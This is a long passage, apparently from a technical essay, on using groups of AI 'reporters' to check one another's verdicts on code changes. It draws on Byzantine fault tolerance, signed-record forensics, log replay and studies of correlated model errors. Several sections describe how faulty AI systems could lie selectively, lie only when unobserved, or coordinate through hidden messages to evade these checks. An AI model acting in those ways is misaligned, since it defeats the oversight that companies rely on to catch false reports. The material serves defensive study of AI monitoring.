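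Independence is the weak point for AI systems, because five copies of the same model would probably be honest or faulty together. In the extreme case where they always share the same status, a 20% chance that one copy is faulty is also a 20% chance that all five are. The error is then 20%, compared with 5.8% for independent members, and adding copies doesn't reduce it.

### Large groups with few checks per member

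Alon and colleagues keep the worst-case assumptions but allow a few members to remain unclassified. In their model, each member checks only its neighbours. They prove that if most members are reliable and the network is well connected, a fixed number of neighbours per member is enough to classify almost every member as reliable or faulty, however large the group is.

To see why, we can link any two neighbours who call each other reliable. If one of them is reliable, so is the other, because a reliable member is never wrong. Each linked group is therefore either all reliable or all faulty. In a well-connected network, the faulty members cannot split the reliable ones into many small groups, so nearly all of them end up in one large group. If this group contains more than half of all members, it must be reliable, and its members' verdicts on their neighbours cover almost everyone else.

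A network is "well connected" here if it meets two conditions for some small fraction δ below one eighth. Any set of up to 2δn members must have more neighbours outside the set than it has members, and any set of at least δn members must have a link to any set of at least n/4. Random networks can meet both conditions with a number of neighbours per member that depends on δ but not on n. The company can then classify all but fewer than δn members with certainty. The members left over are the ones who may have had only faulty testers, so this result is consistent with the rule that everyone needs f testers.

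A reliable majority of one is enough in principle, but the calculation may then take a very long time. The faulty members can form a second large group, and telling the two groups apart requires working out which could belong to a reliable majority. Alon and colleagues prove that finding such a majority is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. If the reliable members exceed half by more than δn, the calculation is quick.

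In a poorly connected network, mutual checks may not identify any reliable members, even when a very large majority are reliable. For example, a hundred reporters might form a ring, each checking the two next to it, with up to 19 faulty. Ten faulty reporters, evenly spaced, divide the others into ten stretches of nine, and the other nine faulty reporters fill one of those stretches. Within each stretch, all the reporters approve of their neighbours, while each of the ten dividers and the reporters on either side of it accuse each other. The reports would look the same whichever stretch was faulty, so the checks cannot establish that any particular reporter is reliable, although 81 of the hundred are.

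### How many faulty members can hide every reliable one

*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) studies this kind of hiding in networks of any shape. It defines m(G) as the smallest number of faulty members that can stop an outsider from identifying even one reliable member of a network G with certainty.

| Who checks whom | m(G) |
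|---|---|
| Everyone checks everyone, n even | n/2 |
| A ring of 100, each checking both neighbours | between 10 and 19 |
| A hub and at least four others, who exchange checks only with the hub | 2 |

The hub arrangement resembles a lead AI system that assigns work to others and reviews it. Two faulty members, the hub and one other, are enough to prevent any member from being cleared. This happens when the hub accuses all the others and they all accuse the hub. The hub must be faulty, because otherwise all the others would be, but any of the others could be the second faulty member.

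A company that could accept a small risk of choosing a faulty reporter would do much better than one that required certainty. With a hub and 99 others, it could pick one of the 99 at random and get a reliable reporter 98 times out of 99. In the ring of a hundred, it could pick a reporter at random from the ten stretches and get a reliable one nine times in ten.

Jin and colleagues also give a fast way to find a reliable member when the number of faulty ones is no more than half of m(G):

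1. Find two neighbours, at least one of which accuses the other, and cross out both.
2. Repeat this until no accusations are left.
3. Accept the largest connected group that remains.

Every pair that the company crosses out contains at least one faulty member, so at least half of the members it removes are faulty. The remaining members all approve of their neighbours, so each connected group is entirely reliable or entirely faulty. Jin and colleagues prove that too few faulty members remain to fill the largest group, so that group is reliable. The company does not need to know m(G) or how many members are faulty.

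An attacker who wants to hide the reliable members has a harder task. Jin and colleagues prove that no fast method can always find a set of members to corrupt whose size is within a fixed multiple of m(G). Their proof assumes a conjecture about networks that many computer scientists use but nobody has proved. The result gives little protection to a company with five reporters, since an attacker could try every possible set. It matters more for networks of thousands of AI systems, although some layouts of that size, such as the hub, still have an obvious weak point.

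Their attacks also rely on faulty members accusing each other. In the ring, the faulty stretch accuses the faulty dividers, just as the honest stretches do. A company that assumed conspirators always vouch for each other would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the record.

### Why the limit is a half here and a third for agreement

Agreement with unsigned messages requires at least 3f + 1 members, while identifying the faulty members requires only 2f + 1, even though identification sounds harder. Barborak and colleagues explain that the two fields started from different assumptions. The 1967 model assumes a central reader and accurate tests, while the problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* has neither.

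Accurate tests probably matter more than the central reader. Suppose the company has two offices, every reporter sends its verdicts directly to both, and D and E send different lies to each. The offices then have different records, but if A, B and C are reliable, both offices will still name D and E, because every record that D and E can produce leads to those two names. In the agreement problem, by contrast, only A knows its own view of the payments change, so if A sends B and C different messages, they have no test to tell which message is true.

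With accurate tests, a group can identify its faulty members without a central reader. Thulasiraman and Su, in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, describe a procedure in which members accept test results only from neighbours that they have tested and found reliable. Correct results then travel along chains of reliable members. If every member has at least f + 1 testers, all the reliable members learn who is faulty. A reliable reporter that checks all the others can identify the faulty ones by itself, however many there are. The majority limit is therefore a limit on what an outsider can learn. In the four-member record, two of the reporters know exactly who is faulty, but the company cannot tell which two they are.

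### Systems that lie about one thing

The 1967 model requires a reliable tester to call a member faulty even if that member lies only when it judges others. Reporter A can't meet this requirement by checking only whether E's answer about the code is right, because E can answer correctly and still lie about the other reporters. Engineers can design a test that exercises every function of a chip, including its ability to test other chips, but reading an AI system's report on one piece of code tests much less of what the system does.

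An AI system that lies about a single item also violates the model's assumption that faults are permanent. Hardware engineers have a similar problem with intermittent faults, such as those that come and go with an unstable circuit. A reliable tester may approve a faulty unit because the fault is absent during the test. Lee and Shin's *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems* cites studies in which more than 80% of the faults in real systems were intermittent or came from passing disturbances.

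Masson (1980), in *Intermittent/Transient Faults in Computer Systems*, gives an example of how intermittent faults make diagnosis harder. Seven units each test three others, which makes 21 verdicts. If three particular units are permanently faulty, their nine verdicts can be anything and the other twelve are fixed. There are then 2⁹ = 512 possible records, each of which identifies the three faulty units. If two of the three are instead faulty only some of the time, the five verdicts that reliable units give on those two can also be pass or fail. There are then 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible records, and about 95% of them are useless for diagnosis.

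One remedy is to label a unit faulty only when nothing else could explain the test results. Lee and Shin explain that such methods never label a good unit faulty but can miss many intermittently faulty ones. They prefer probabilistic methods, most of which need estimates of how often each kind of unit fails a test. The methods they survey for intermittent faults also assume that the results of different units' tests are statistically independent.

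An AI system that lies selectively would be harder to catch than a faulty circuit. If it lies about one change in a thousand, and the others check its reports on ten changes picked at random, the chance that the ten include a lie is about 1%. Unlike a circuit, an AI system that could recognise a test might lie only when it expected nobody to check, and the chance would then be lower still.

The company could instead apply the model to one item at a time. "Reliable" would then mean reliable about this payments change, and each new change would need a new check record. Two of five reporters could lie about today's change and a different two about tomorrow's, and the company could identify the liars both times, as long as the other three could examine the disputed claims and judge them correctly. The drawback is that even after showing B is reliable about today's change, the company would have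 to check B again for tomorrow's. If it catches D lying, it can still withdraw D for good.

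## Can signed records expose faulty members who are in the majority?

Under the majority limit, an accusation is only one reporter's word against another's. If D tells A that the payments change is safe and tells B that it is unsafe, A and B can both accuse D, but the company cannot tell a true accusation from a false one. With digital signatures, A and B can prove the contradiction by handing over D's two signed statements. This works however many of the other reporters are faulty, because none of them can forge D's signature.

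Two conflicting signed answers from the same reporter prove a fault only if the rules forbid them. An honest AI system might revise its assessment of the code, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. The company therefore needs a rule such as one signed answer per reporter per round. A reporter that revises its answer then has to wait for the next round and tell everyone.

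### A split among four members

Suppose four reporters, A to D, each control a payment server and accept a decision once they have three matching votes. This rule is safe with one faulty member, but A and B are both faulty. They vote "safe" to C and "unsafe" to D while messages between C and D are slow. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a split of this kind as a test for software that finds culprits. The test simulates each faulty member by running two copies of it under the same identity, and each copy talks to only one of the honest members.

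| Honest member | Decision | Signed votes it holds |
|---|---|---|
| C | safe | A, B, C |
| D | unsafe | A, B, D |

When the company notices that its servers are running different programs, it collects both sets of votes. A and B appear in both sets, and honest members vote only once, so A and B are faulty. The company can conclude this without trusting C or D and without knowing f. Half the group is faulty, so a check record alone could not have guaranteed this result.

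The culprits are harder to find if they never vote twice in the same round. In the first round, C might accept "safe" on the votes of A, B and C while D hears nothing. A new leader then asks the members whether they have already committed to an answer. A, B and D reply that they have not, which is true only of D. Their three replies allow the group to vote again, and D accepts "unsafe" on the votes of A, B and D. Each round looks normal by itself, but comparing A's and B's signed commitments from the first round with their signed denials at the start of the second proves that they lied. In Castro and Liskov's voting system, the new leader must send out the denials to justify its proposal, so an honest member will have a copy.

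### How many culprits a group can prove guilty

Sheng and colleagues found that the number of members who can be proved guilty depends on details that don't affect agreement. They compared three versions of HotStuff, a later voting procedure, all of which tolerate t faulty members out of 3t + 1. In the first version, each vote names the earlier round that justifies it. In the second, each vote contains a hash of the justification, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In either version, an investigator can prove at least t + 1 members guilty after a split. In the third version, votes contain neither, and the investigator can prove only one member guilty, because a faulty voter can withhold the proposal it was answering and nobody can show what that proposal was.

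A variant of Castro and Liskov's system uses authentication codes instead of signatures on its votes, and it leaves no proof of who sent them. The codes depend on a key that the sender and receiver share. D can check that a vote came from A, but D could also have used the key to make up that vote, so D's copy doesn't prove to the company that A sent it.

*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) describes a procedure designed mainly for accountability. It reaches agreement if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. If a third or more are faulty and two honest members disagree, every honest member eventually obtains proof against at least a third of the group. This holds for any number of faulty members, provided at least two members are honest. A blockchain using the procedure still handled more than 10,000 transactions per second on 80 machines.

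For a group of 100 members, the guarantees compare as follows. LibraBFT, a version of HotStuff, was the agreement procedure of the Diem cryptocurrency.

| Procedure | Most faulty members it allows for | Members it proves guilty | Honest records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and Liskov's, with signatures | 66 | at least 34 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes name the earlier round | 66 | at least 34 | 1 |
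| HotStuff, votes contain a hash | 66 | at least 34 | 34 |
| LibraBFT | 98 | at least 34 | 1 |
| Polygraph | any number | at least 34 | each honest member has its own proof |

The limit of 66 in the first three rows is one less than a quorum. With 67 faulty members, they can form a quorum by themselves and keep the incriminating messages away from every honest member. LibraBFT avoids this because members must have the full contents of a proposal before they vote or accept a result, so the evidence still reaches the honest members.

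*Polygraph*'s guarantee is for members of the group. Civit and colleagues point out that once two-thirds of the members are faulty, the faulty members can rewrite the group's history, and an outside client cannot tell their version from the honest one. A company that only reads its reporters' final records is such a client. It would do better to run its own member that receives every message as the others send it.

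No procedure can guarantee the conviction of more than about a third of the group, because a third is enough to cause a split and any other faulty members can behave correctly throughout. In a group of seven with five faulty, LibraBFT might convict three, leaving two faulty members among the remaining four. Mutual checks could not identify those two.

More recent work extends this kind of proof to other procedures. *Accountable Byzantine Consensus* (2023) defines an accountable procedure as one that proves at least n − 2t members guilty after a disagreement, where t is the number of faults it tolerates. This is the smallest possible overlap between two quorums of n − t members. In *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, Civit, Collins and colleagues (2026) add a final round to any agreement procedure, in which members sign their decisions. Faulty members can then cause disagreement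 only by signing conflicting statements in that round, whatever they did before it. To reduce the number of messages, a randomly chosen committee signs for the whole group, so the proof identifies about a third of the committee instead of a third of the group.

Procedures that rely on deadlines to tolerate the largest possible faulty minority have n = 2t + 1 members, so the same formula, n − 2t, gives only one conviction. Sheng and colleagues prove that no such procedure can guarantee more than one, even if the investigator has the records of every honest member.

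### Proof arrives after the damage

Signed records provide proof against members who have already caused a split. Civit and colleagues prove that when a third or more of the members may be faulty, no procedure can guarantee finding this evidence before a second honest member makes a conflicting decision. With such a guarantee, that member could withhold its decision and the group would always avoid disagreement, which is known to be impossible. The payment servers may therefore be running different programs by the time anyone can prove who was responsible.

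Honest members also have to agree on whom to remove. In *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025), Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note that proofs alone do not ensure this, since different members may have proofs against different culprits. They add a recovery procedure in which honest members pass on everything they have received, agree on a list of culprits and restart with a smaller group. The procedure works only if messages arrive within a known time limit during the recovery.

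### Checking a member against its program

Equivocation is not the only fault that leaves proof. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that can expose a member for sending a message that its known program would not have sent, provided the message affects an honest member. It works in four steps:

1. Each member logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry includes a hash that depends on all the entries before it, so by signing the latest hash a member commits to its whole history.
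2. Senders and receivers exchange signed hashes with each message. A member therefore cannot leave out a message to an honest member, or invent one from it, without contradicting its own signature.
3. Other members act as witnesses. They compare the signed hashes to make sure that the member has a single log and does not show different logs to different people.
4. The witnesses run a reference copy of the member's program on the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the member is faulty, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the run.

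This settles the earlier example in which two machines sent numbers from 1 to 10 to a third, which reported a total of 23. With logs, the machine that received the total can request the two signed numbers. If either is above 10, its sender is faulty. If they do not add up to 23, the adding machine is faulty.

The system does not need an honest majority. One honest witness is enough to expose a faulty member, because it can show its evidence to everyone else. Faulty witnesses can withhold evidence, but they cannot fabricate it. In a group of 100 with 50 faulty members, assigning 50 witnesses to each member guarantees that every faulty member has at least one honest witness. If the witnesses are chosen at random, Haeberlen and colleagues' formula gives 14 per member for a 99% chance that every member has at least one honest witness. With 80 faulty members, 42 are needed.

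### Faults that leave no proof

Not every fault produces evidence of this kind. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov divide all faults into four classes and prove that a group can detect only two of them in general:

| Class | What honest members can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | A suspect sent messages that a correct member would never send | D signs both "safe" and "unsafe" in one round |
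| Omission | A suspect failed to send a required message, but only if the message never arrives | D does not send its answer to B |
| Ambiguous | Someone is faulty, but perhaps not one of the suspects | The total is 23 and only the adding machine is under suspicion |
| Non-observable | Nothing, since everything they saw could have happened with no faults | D believes the change is safe but tells everyone it is unsafe |

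Groups can detect the first two classes, and can deal with an ambiguous fault by widening the list of suspects. Nothing similar helps with a non-observable fault. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log is consistent, its signatures are valid and its program has processed the false reading correctly. Exposing the fault would take other information, such as a satellite image or reports from nearby stations.

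Secret cooperation can also be non-observable. If D privately tells E how to vote and E hides the message, no honest member sees it. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults unimportant in practice, because the faulty members still behave correctly towards everyone else. That is reasonable for a file server, because the reference program defines its correct behaviour. It is less reassuring for AI reporters, because D and E may be using the secret message to coordinate a false verdict that breaks no rule about messages.

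### Why silence is different

A missing message is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove a fault. If B says that D never answered, D may have stayed silent, the network may be slow, or B may be lying. PeerReview therefore lists an unresponsive member as suspected and clears it when it responds. Until then, honest members can refuse to deal with it.

Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, study groups that stop making decisions because some members withhold their votes. Such a group can reliably convict the culprits, rather than just suspect them, only if fewer than half its members are faulty and the network is unreliable less than half the time. The paper proves this for procedures that also give the usual guarantees when message delays are uncertain. If faulty members instead cause conflicting decisions, suitable procedures can convict some of them even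 when all but two members are faulty.

The reason is similar to the two-halves argument. The evidence that a member was silent consists of other members' statements that they heard nothing from it. If an honest minority's statements were enough to convict a member, a faulty majority could convict an honest member by making the same statements. Honest members may also look silent as often as faulty ones do if the network is unreliable at least half the time.

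Even within these limits, the method in *Accountable Liveness* can convict fewer faulty members when the network is less reliable. With 30 members, of whom up to 14 may be faulty, the method can convict about 10 after a stoppage if the network is always reliable, 8 if it is unreliable a fifth of the time and 6 if it is unreliable a third of the time.

A faulty member can also ignore a few members and answer the rest. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a single faulty member ignores f or fewer honest members, outsiders cannot tell whether it ignored them or they accused it falsely. The paper's method convicts a member only if more than half the group accuses it. In one 31-member example, each faulty member can ignore up to ten honest ones without punishment, but is convicted if it ignores an eleventh. A lower threshold would catch more faulty members but also produce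 many false convictions. When the network lost 2% of messages, a threshold of f + 1 accusers led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest members, compared with 0.002% for the majority threshold.

### Re-running an AI system's output

PeerReview's replay step requires a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. A company could try to meet this condition by logging which model a reporter used, its full input, and the random numbers that selected each word. Anyone with a copy of the model could then repeat the run. A matching output would show that the declared model produces that report. A mismatch would suggest that the reporter used a different model or that somebody edited the report. The company could run this check without understanding the payments code, but it would need a copy of the model, which a vendor might not provide.

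Two honest runs can also differ. Chips round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and how it groups the work. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. A checker can allow for this by feeding the logged text back through the model and checking whether each word was a plausible choice.

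Such a comparison is a statistical test, so it can flag honest outputs and miss dishonest ones. If honest outputs failed it 1% of the time, an audit of 1,000 honest outputs would produce about ten false alarms. The company could judge each reporter by its failure rate over many outputs, but it might then miss a reporter that substituted a single answer.

Even an exact match does not show that a report is true. In PeerReview, the reference program defines correct behaviour, but here it is the model under suspicion. If D's training has led it to call safe code unsafe, a second run will produce the same false answer and D will pass the audit. An evaluation simulator, which repeats a human evaluator's mistakes, would pass for the same reason.

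Logs are more useful for checking what a reporter did than whether its judgment was right. If D says that it ran the payment tests and they all passed, the company can look for the results in D's log, and D cannot invent them if the test server signs them. But if D says that it read the code and found no flaw, the log can confirm only that D received the code. When three of the five reporters sign the same false verdict and never contradict themselves, their signatures prove only who said what, so the company still has to decide which reporters to believe.

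## What if honest AI systems are wrong together?

The majority limit assumes that every honest reporter judges the others correctly. But honest AI systems make mistakes, and one mistake can do as much damage as one more liar. Suppose the payments change has a flaw. A and B find it, while D and E lie and call the change safe. C is honest but misses the flaw and also answers "safe". The vote is then three to two for installing a flawed program.

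The check record makes things worse. C, D and E agree with one another, so each calls the other two reliable and calls A and B faulty. A and B therefore have three accusers each, while C, D and E have two each. With f = 2, the counting rule from the 1967 model identifies A and B as the faulty reporters, although only they were right.

### Letting the majority override a bad model

In April 2025, deVadoss and Artzt proposed applying Byzantine fault tolerance to AI safety. A developer would run several models on the same input and have them vote, instead of trying to make one model safe. If some produced "faulty, incorrect, or malicious data", the majority could override them. The design uses the usual 3f + 1 models to tolerate f bad ones.

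One of their examples is a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four judge that an object on the road is a plastic bag. The fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake, but the others outvote it and the car drives on. The car would also drive on if the object were a person and the four had all mistaken it for a bag.

They also suggest restarting or replacing a module that the others regularly outvote. This makes sense if the majority is usually right, but it could remove a reporter that was better than the rest at finding flaws.

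deVadoss and Artzt recognise the problem. They note that the guarantee is void if a single design flaw can affect more than f modules at once, and that models with the same bias could consistently agree on a bad decision. Their remedy is diversity: different architectures, training data and vendors. The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. The proposal therefore depends on how often different AI models make the same mistake.

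### The honest quorum problem

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) works out what remains of the guarantee when honest members share mistakes. In its opening example, someone proposes giving a software account write access to a live system that it could previously only read. Several AI validators examine the same request and evidence. They all follow the voting rules, sign one vote each and answer on time. A quorum approves the request, but the change breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system separate.

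The honest quorum problem arises when enough honest members approve something false for the group to accept it. He and Yu call any member honest if it follows the voting rules, whether or not it believes its own vote. They prove that no rule based only on the votes can rule this out:

1. Take any rule that decides from the visible record, meaning who voted, how they voted and whether the signatures are valid. Unless the rule never accepts anything, it accepts at least one record. Call that record T.
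2. Imagine a world in which the payments change is safe and the reporters produce T.
3. Imagine another world in which the change has a flaw, every honest reporter misses it, and the reporters again produce T.
4. The rule has only T to go on, so it accepts the change in both worlds. In one of them it has accepted a flawed change.

Nobody has to lie in either world, so the result holds even when f = 0. Requiring a unanimous vote or weighting some reporters more heavily doesn't help, because the argument covers every way of using the record. However, the proof places no restriction on which mistakes honest reporters can make, and it doesn't show how likely the bad world is.

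He and Yu conclude that a group needs at least one of four things besides votes:

- a procedure that always determines correctly whether a claim is true
- a verifier that the group has reason to trust
- independent evidence for the claim
- a limit on how many honest members will approve the same false claim

The company lacks the first two, so unless it can find independent evidence, it has to rely on the last item.

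Copies of one model make such a limit harder to achieve. Suppose a group of ten accepts a claim on seven votes, and seven of its members are copies of the same model. If all the copies share a blind spot that covers one flawed change in a hundred, the group will accept at least 1% of flawed changes. He and Yu prove that adding more copies can't reduce this minimum. The company can avoid it by keeping the copies of any one model, together with the f faulty members, too few to form a quorum, though different models might still share the blind spot.

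### How many honest mistakes a vote can absorb

He and Yu add two numbers to the usual n, f and q. Let e be the largest number of honest reporters that will approve the same false claim. Let u be the largest number of honest votes that a true claim will lose because reporters reject it, abstain or answer too late. The quorum q must then meet three conditions:

- **The group accepts no false claim.** A false claim can get f votes from faulty reporters and e from honest ones, so q > f + e.
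- **The group accepts no two conflicting claims.** This is the overlap rule for quorums, 2q − n > f. Honest mistakes don't affect it, because a mistaken reporter still votes only once.
- **The group can accept true claims.** There are at least n − f honest reporters, of which u may fail to support a true claim, and the faulty ones may withhold their votes. So q can be at most n − f − u.

For ten reporters with f = 2 and u = 1, the conditions give:

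| e | Smallest q that blocks false claims | Smallest q that prevents conflicts | Largest q that true claims can reach | Values of q that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | none |

When e = 5, a false claim could collect seven votes and a true claim might collect only seven, so counting votes cannot tell them apart.

In general, a suitable quorum exists only if n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. With no honest mistakes, the second condition is the familiar n > 3f. A cruder method counts mistaken reporters as Byzantine and requires 3(f + e) + 1 reporters. With f = 2, e = 3 and u = 1, the cruder method requires 16 reporters and the exact conditions require only nine, because mistaken honest reporters don't equivocate.

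If the company reads all the votes itself, conflicting decisions are impossible and the only remaining condition is n > 2f + e + u. With e = u = 0, this matches the majority limit, n ≥ 2f + 1, although here the group tolerates its faulty members without necessarily identifying them. If two of five reporters are faulty, the condition holds only if the honest ones make no mistakes, so C's mistake was enough to install the flawed program. If only one were faulty, the five could tolerate two honest errors, such as e = 1 and u = 1 with a quorum of three.

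### Estimating e

To estimate e, the company would collect many changes it knows are flawed and have all the reporters judge them. For each change, it would count the honest approvals. It would then choose a value that the count rarely exceeds and add a margin for the limited sample size. It could estimate u the same way from changes it knows are sound.

He and Yu illustrate the method with invented numbers for groups of seven with f = 1. For seven copies of one model, e = 5 and u = 2. A quorum of seven is then needed to block false claims, but a true claim is guaranteed only four votes. For seven reporters based on three different models, e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. The example shows how diversity could make a vote possible, but because the numbers are invented, it isn't evidence that diversity helps this much.

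Estimating how often a rare failure happens requires a large sample. If the company tests 500 flawed changes and the honest approvals never exceed e, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that they exceed e less than about 0.6% of the time. He and Yu point out that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one failure in a million.

Measuring how often pairs of reporters err together isn't enough either. Suppose three reporters are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, an eighth of the time or never, with the same figures for pairs. The company therefore has to measure errors across the whole group.

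It also can only measure this on changes whose flaws it already knows about, and reporters may share more mistakes on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineers to find. Training an honest reporter has the same problem.

An adversary who chooses the tasks can make the estimate useless. Suppose eight of ten reporters miss a kind of flaw that occurs in only one in 10,000 routine changes. An estimate based on routine changes would barely reflect it, but an attacker who discovered the weakness could put that flaw into every change it submitted. A faulty reporter that also writes code could do the same. He and Yu note that the limit would then have to hold for every task the attacker might choose, and a sample of ordinary tasks can't establish that.

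They would let an estimate of e expire, typically after 30 days, and revoke it whenever a model, its tools or its sources of information change. The company would then have to use a stricter threshold or human review.

### How often AI systems make the same mistake

Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s. In 1985 Avizienis described N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Their experiment showed, as He and Yu recount, that separately written programs can fail together. deVadoss and Artzt recommend N-version programming for AI, but AI models may have more in common than programs by separate teams, because many learn from the same text.

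Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers. More accurate reporters would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be harder for other reporters to catch.

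Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so we should expect models to agree on wrong answers more often than they would by choosing at random. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. A grader tended to overrate models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. It underrated models that were more accurate, because it couldn't recognise the right answer to a question it had got wrong. Reporter C makes both errors when it approves of D and E and accuses A and B.

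One test in *Taxi* (2026) resembles the payments example. Four AI agents, based on 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, examined 2,737 warnings from security-scanning software and decided which ones pointed to real vulnerabilities. All four misjudged the same 574 warnings. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about 120.

Nearly half of these shared errors came from a single code repository, where the labels may be wrong. Only 5% of its warnings were labeled as real, but the code that the agents cited looks exploitable. Without that repository, all four agents were still wrong about 309 warnings, almost five times the roughly 65 expected if their errors were independent.

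The largest set of votes comes from Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items with known answers, including 357 programs, 157 of them with a planted bug. They summarised the shared errors as a correlation between hidden scores, where 0 means models err independently and 1 means they err on the same items. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for models from different families. Its median was 1.00 for repeated samples from a single model, so taking the majority of three answers from the same model gained almost nothing.

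*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives even higher figures for forecasting. Over 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations exaggerate the models' shared bias, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Does taking a majority still help?

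In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling makes answers more truthful. They put 335 yes-or-no questions to five open models, 25 times each, and combined the votes in five ways, including a simple majority, weighting by confidence, and choosing whichever answer was more popular than the models had predicted. None of these methods consistently beat asking one model once.

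Polling a single model 25 times raised its accuracy from 74% to 80% on a set of factual questions. The same method lowered another model's accuracy from 12% to 9% on a set of expert questions. Either change could be chance, because the samples were small, with only 35 expert questions. Giving more weight to confident answers failed because the models' confidence matched other models' answers about as closely as it matched the truth.

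In another test, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. This suggests that models share habits as well as beliefs.

Polling has worked in other experiments. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and agreement among different models decided which to choose. This beat taking that model's own most common answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

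The number of possible answers may explain part of the difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between how often two models are wrong on the same question and how often they then give the same wrong answer. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so mistaken models may scatter their votes and let a correct minority win. When the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", as in the votes on the payments change, all the mistaken reporters vote for the same one.

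### The error that more reporters cannot remove

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate what happens when a group of correlated models grows without limit. In their model, a reporter's score on a question is

√ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × (the reporter's own luck),

where U measures how easy the question is for everyone and ρ is the correlation. Both U and the luck follow a standard normal distribution. The reporter is wrong if its score falls below a cutoff, which depends on its overall error rate p.

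In a very large group, the individual luck averages out, so the result depends only on U. The majority is wrong whenever the question is so hard that more than half the reporters fail. The probability of this is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Some values are:

| Correlation ρ | Minimum error if each reporter is wrong 20% of the time | Minimum error if each is wrong 5% of the time |
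|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% | 3.3% |

Five independent reporters that are each wrong 20% of the time have a combined error rate of 5.8%. With a correlation of 0.6, which is typical of the different model families that Li and Hai tested, the combined error rate cannot fall below 13.9%, however many reporters are added. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers would do better under these assumptions.

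The formula assumes that all reporters are equally accurate and equally correlated, but real models differ in both. Li and Hai tested a fuller version that used separate measurements for each model and each pair of models. It predicted the groups' losses on new questions better (R² = 0.967) than a version that assumed independence (R² = 0.840).

Even a weak correlation between advisers makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers that were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 67.

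Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a large majority if honest reporters' votes are more strongly correlated on flawed code than on sound code. In that case, the company might have more reason to worry about ten votes for "safe" than about nine.

### Treating wrong answers as crashes

Some designers use fewer reporters by applying the 2f + 1 rule, which is meant for systems whose members can only fail by crashing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design from the software company Lyzr. The design breaks work into small steps, gives each step to several AI agents and takes the most common answer. It treats a wrong answer as a crash because the agent does not intend to deceive.

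A crashed agent only withholds its vote, but a mistaken agent adds a vote to the wrong answer. When a central program counts the votes, 2f + 1 agents are still enough if no more than f of them are wrong, but f is hard to choose. Patel and colleagues assume that errors are independent. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, they calculate that the group's error rate is 0.11% with five agents and 3.4 per million with 13. With a correlation of 0.6, Turkmen and colleagues' formula gives a minimum group error rate of 1.7%, or about 17,000 per million, however many agents vote.

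Patel and colleagues justify independence partly by giving each agent a different random seed. Different seeds make a model's answers vary, but a question that is hard for the model remains hard whatever the seed. They also assume that wrong agents rarely agree. According to their formula, the probability that all the wrong agents give the same answer is at most 1 divided by the number of wrong answers available. When the choice is between "safe" and "unsafe", there is only one wrong answer, so the limit is 1 and the assumption rules out nothing. The assumption is more plausible for tasks with many possible answers, such as copying a figure from a contract.

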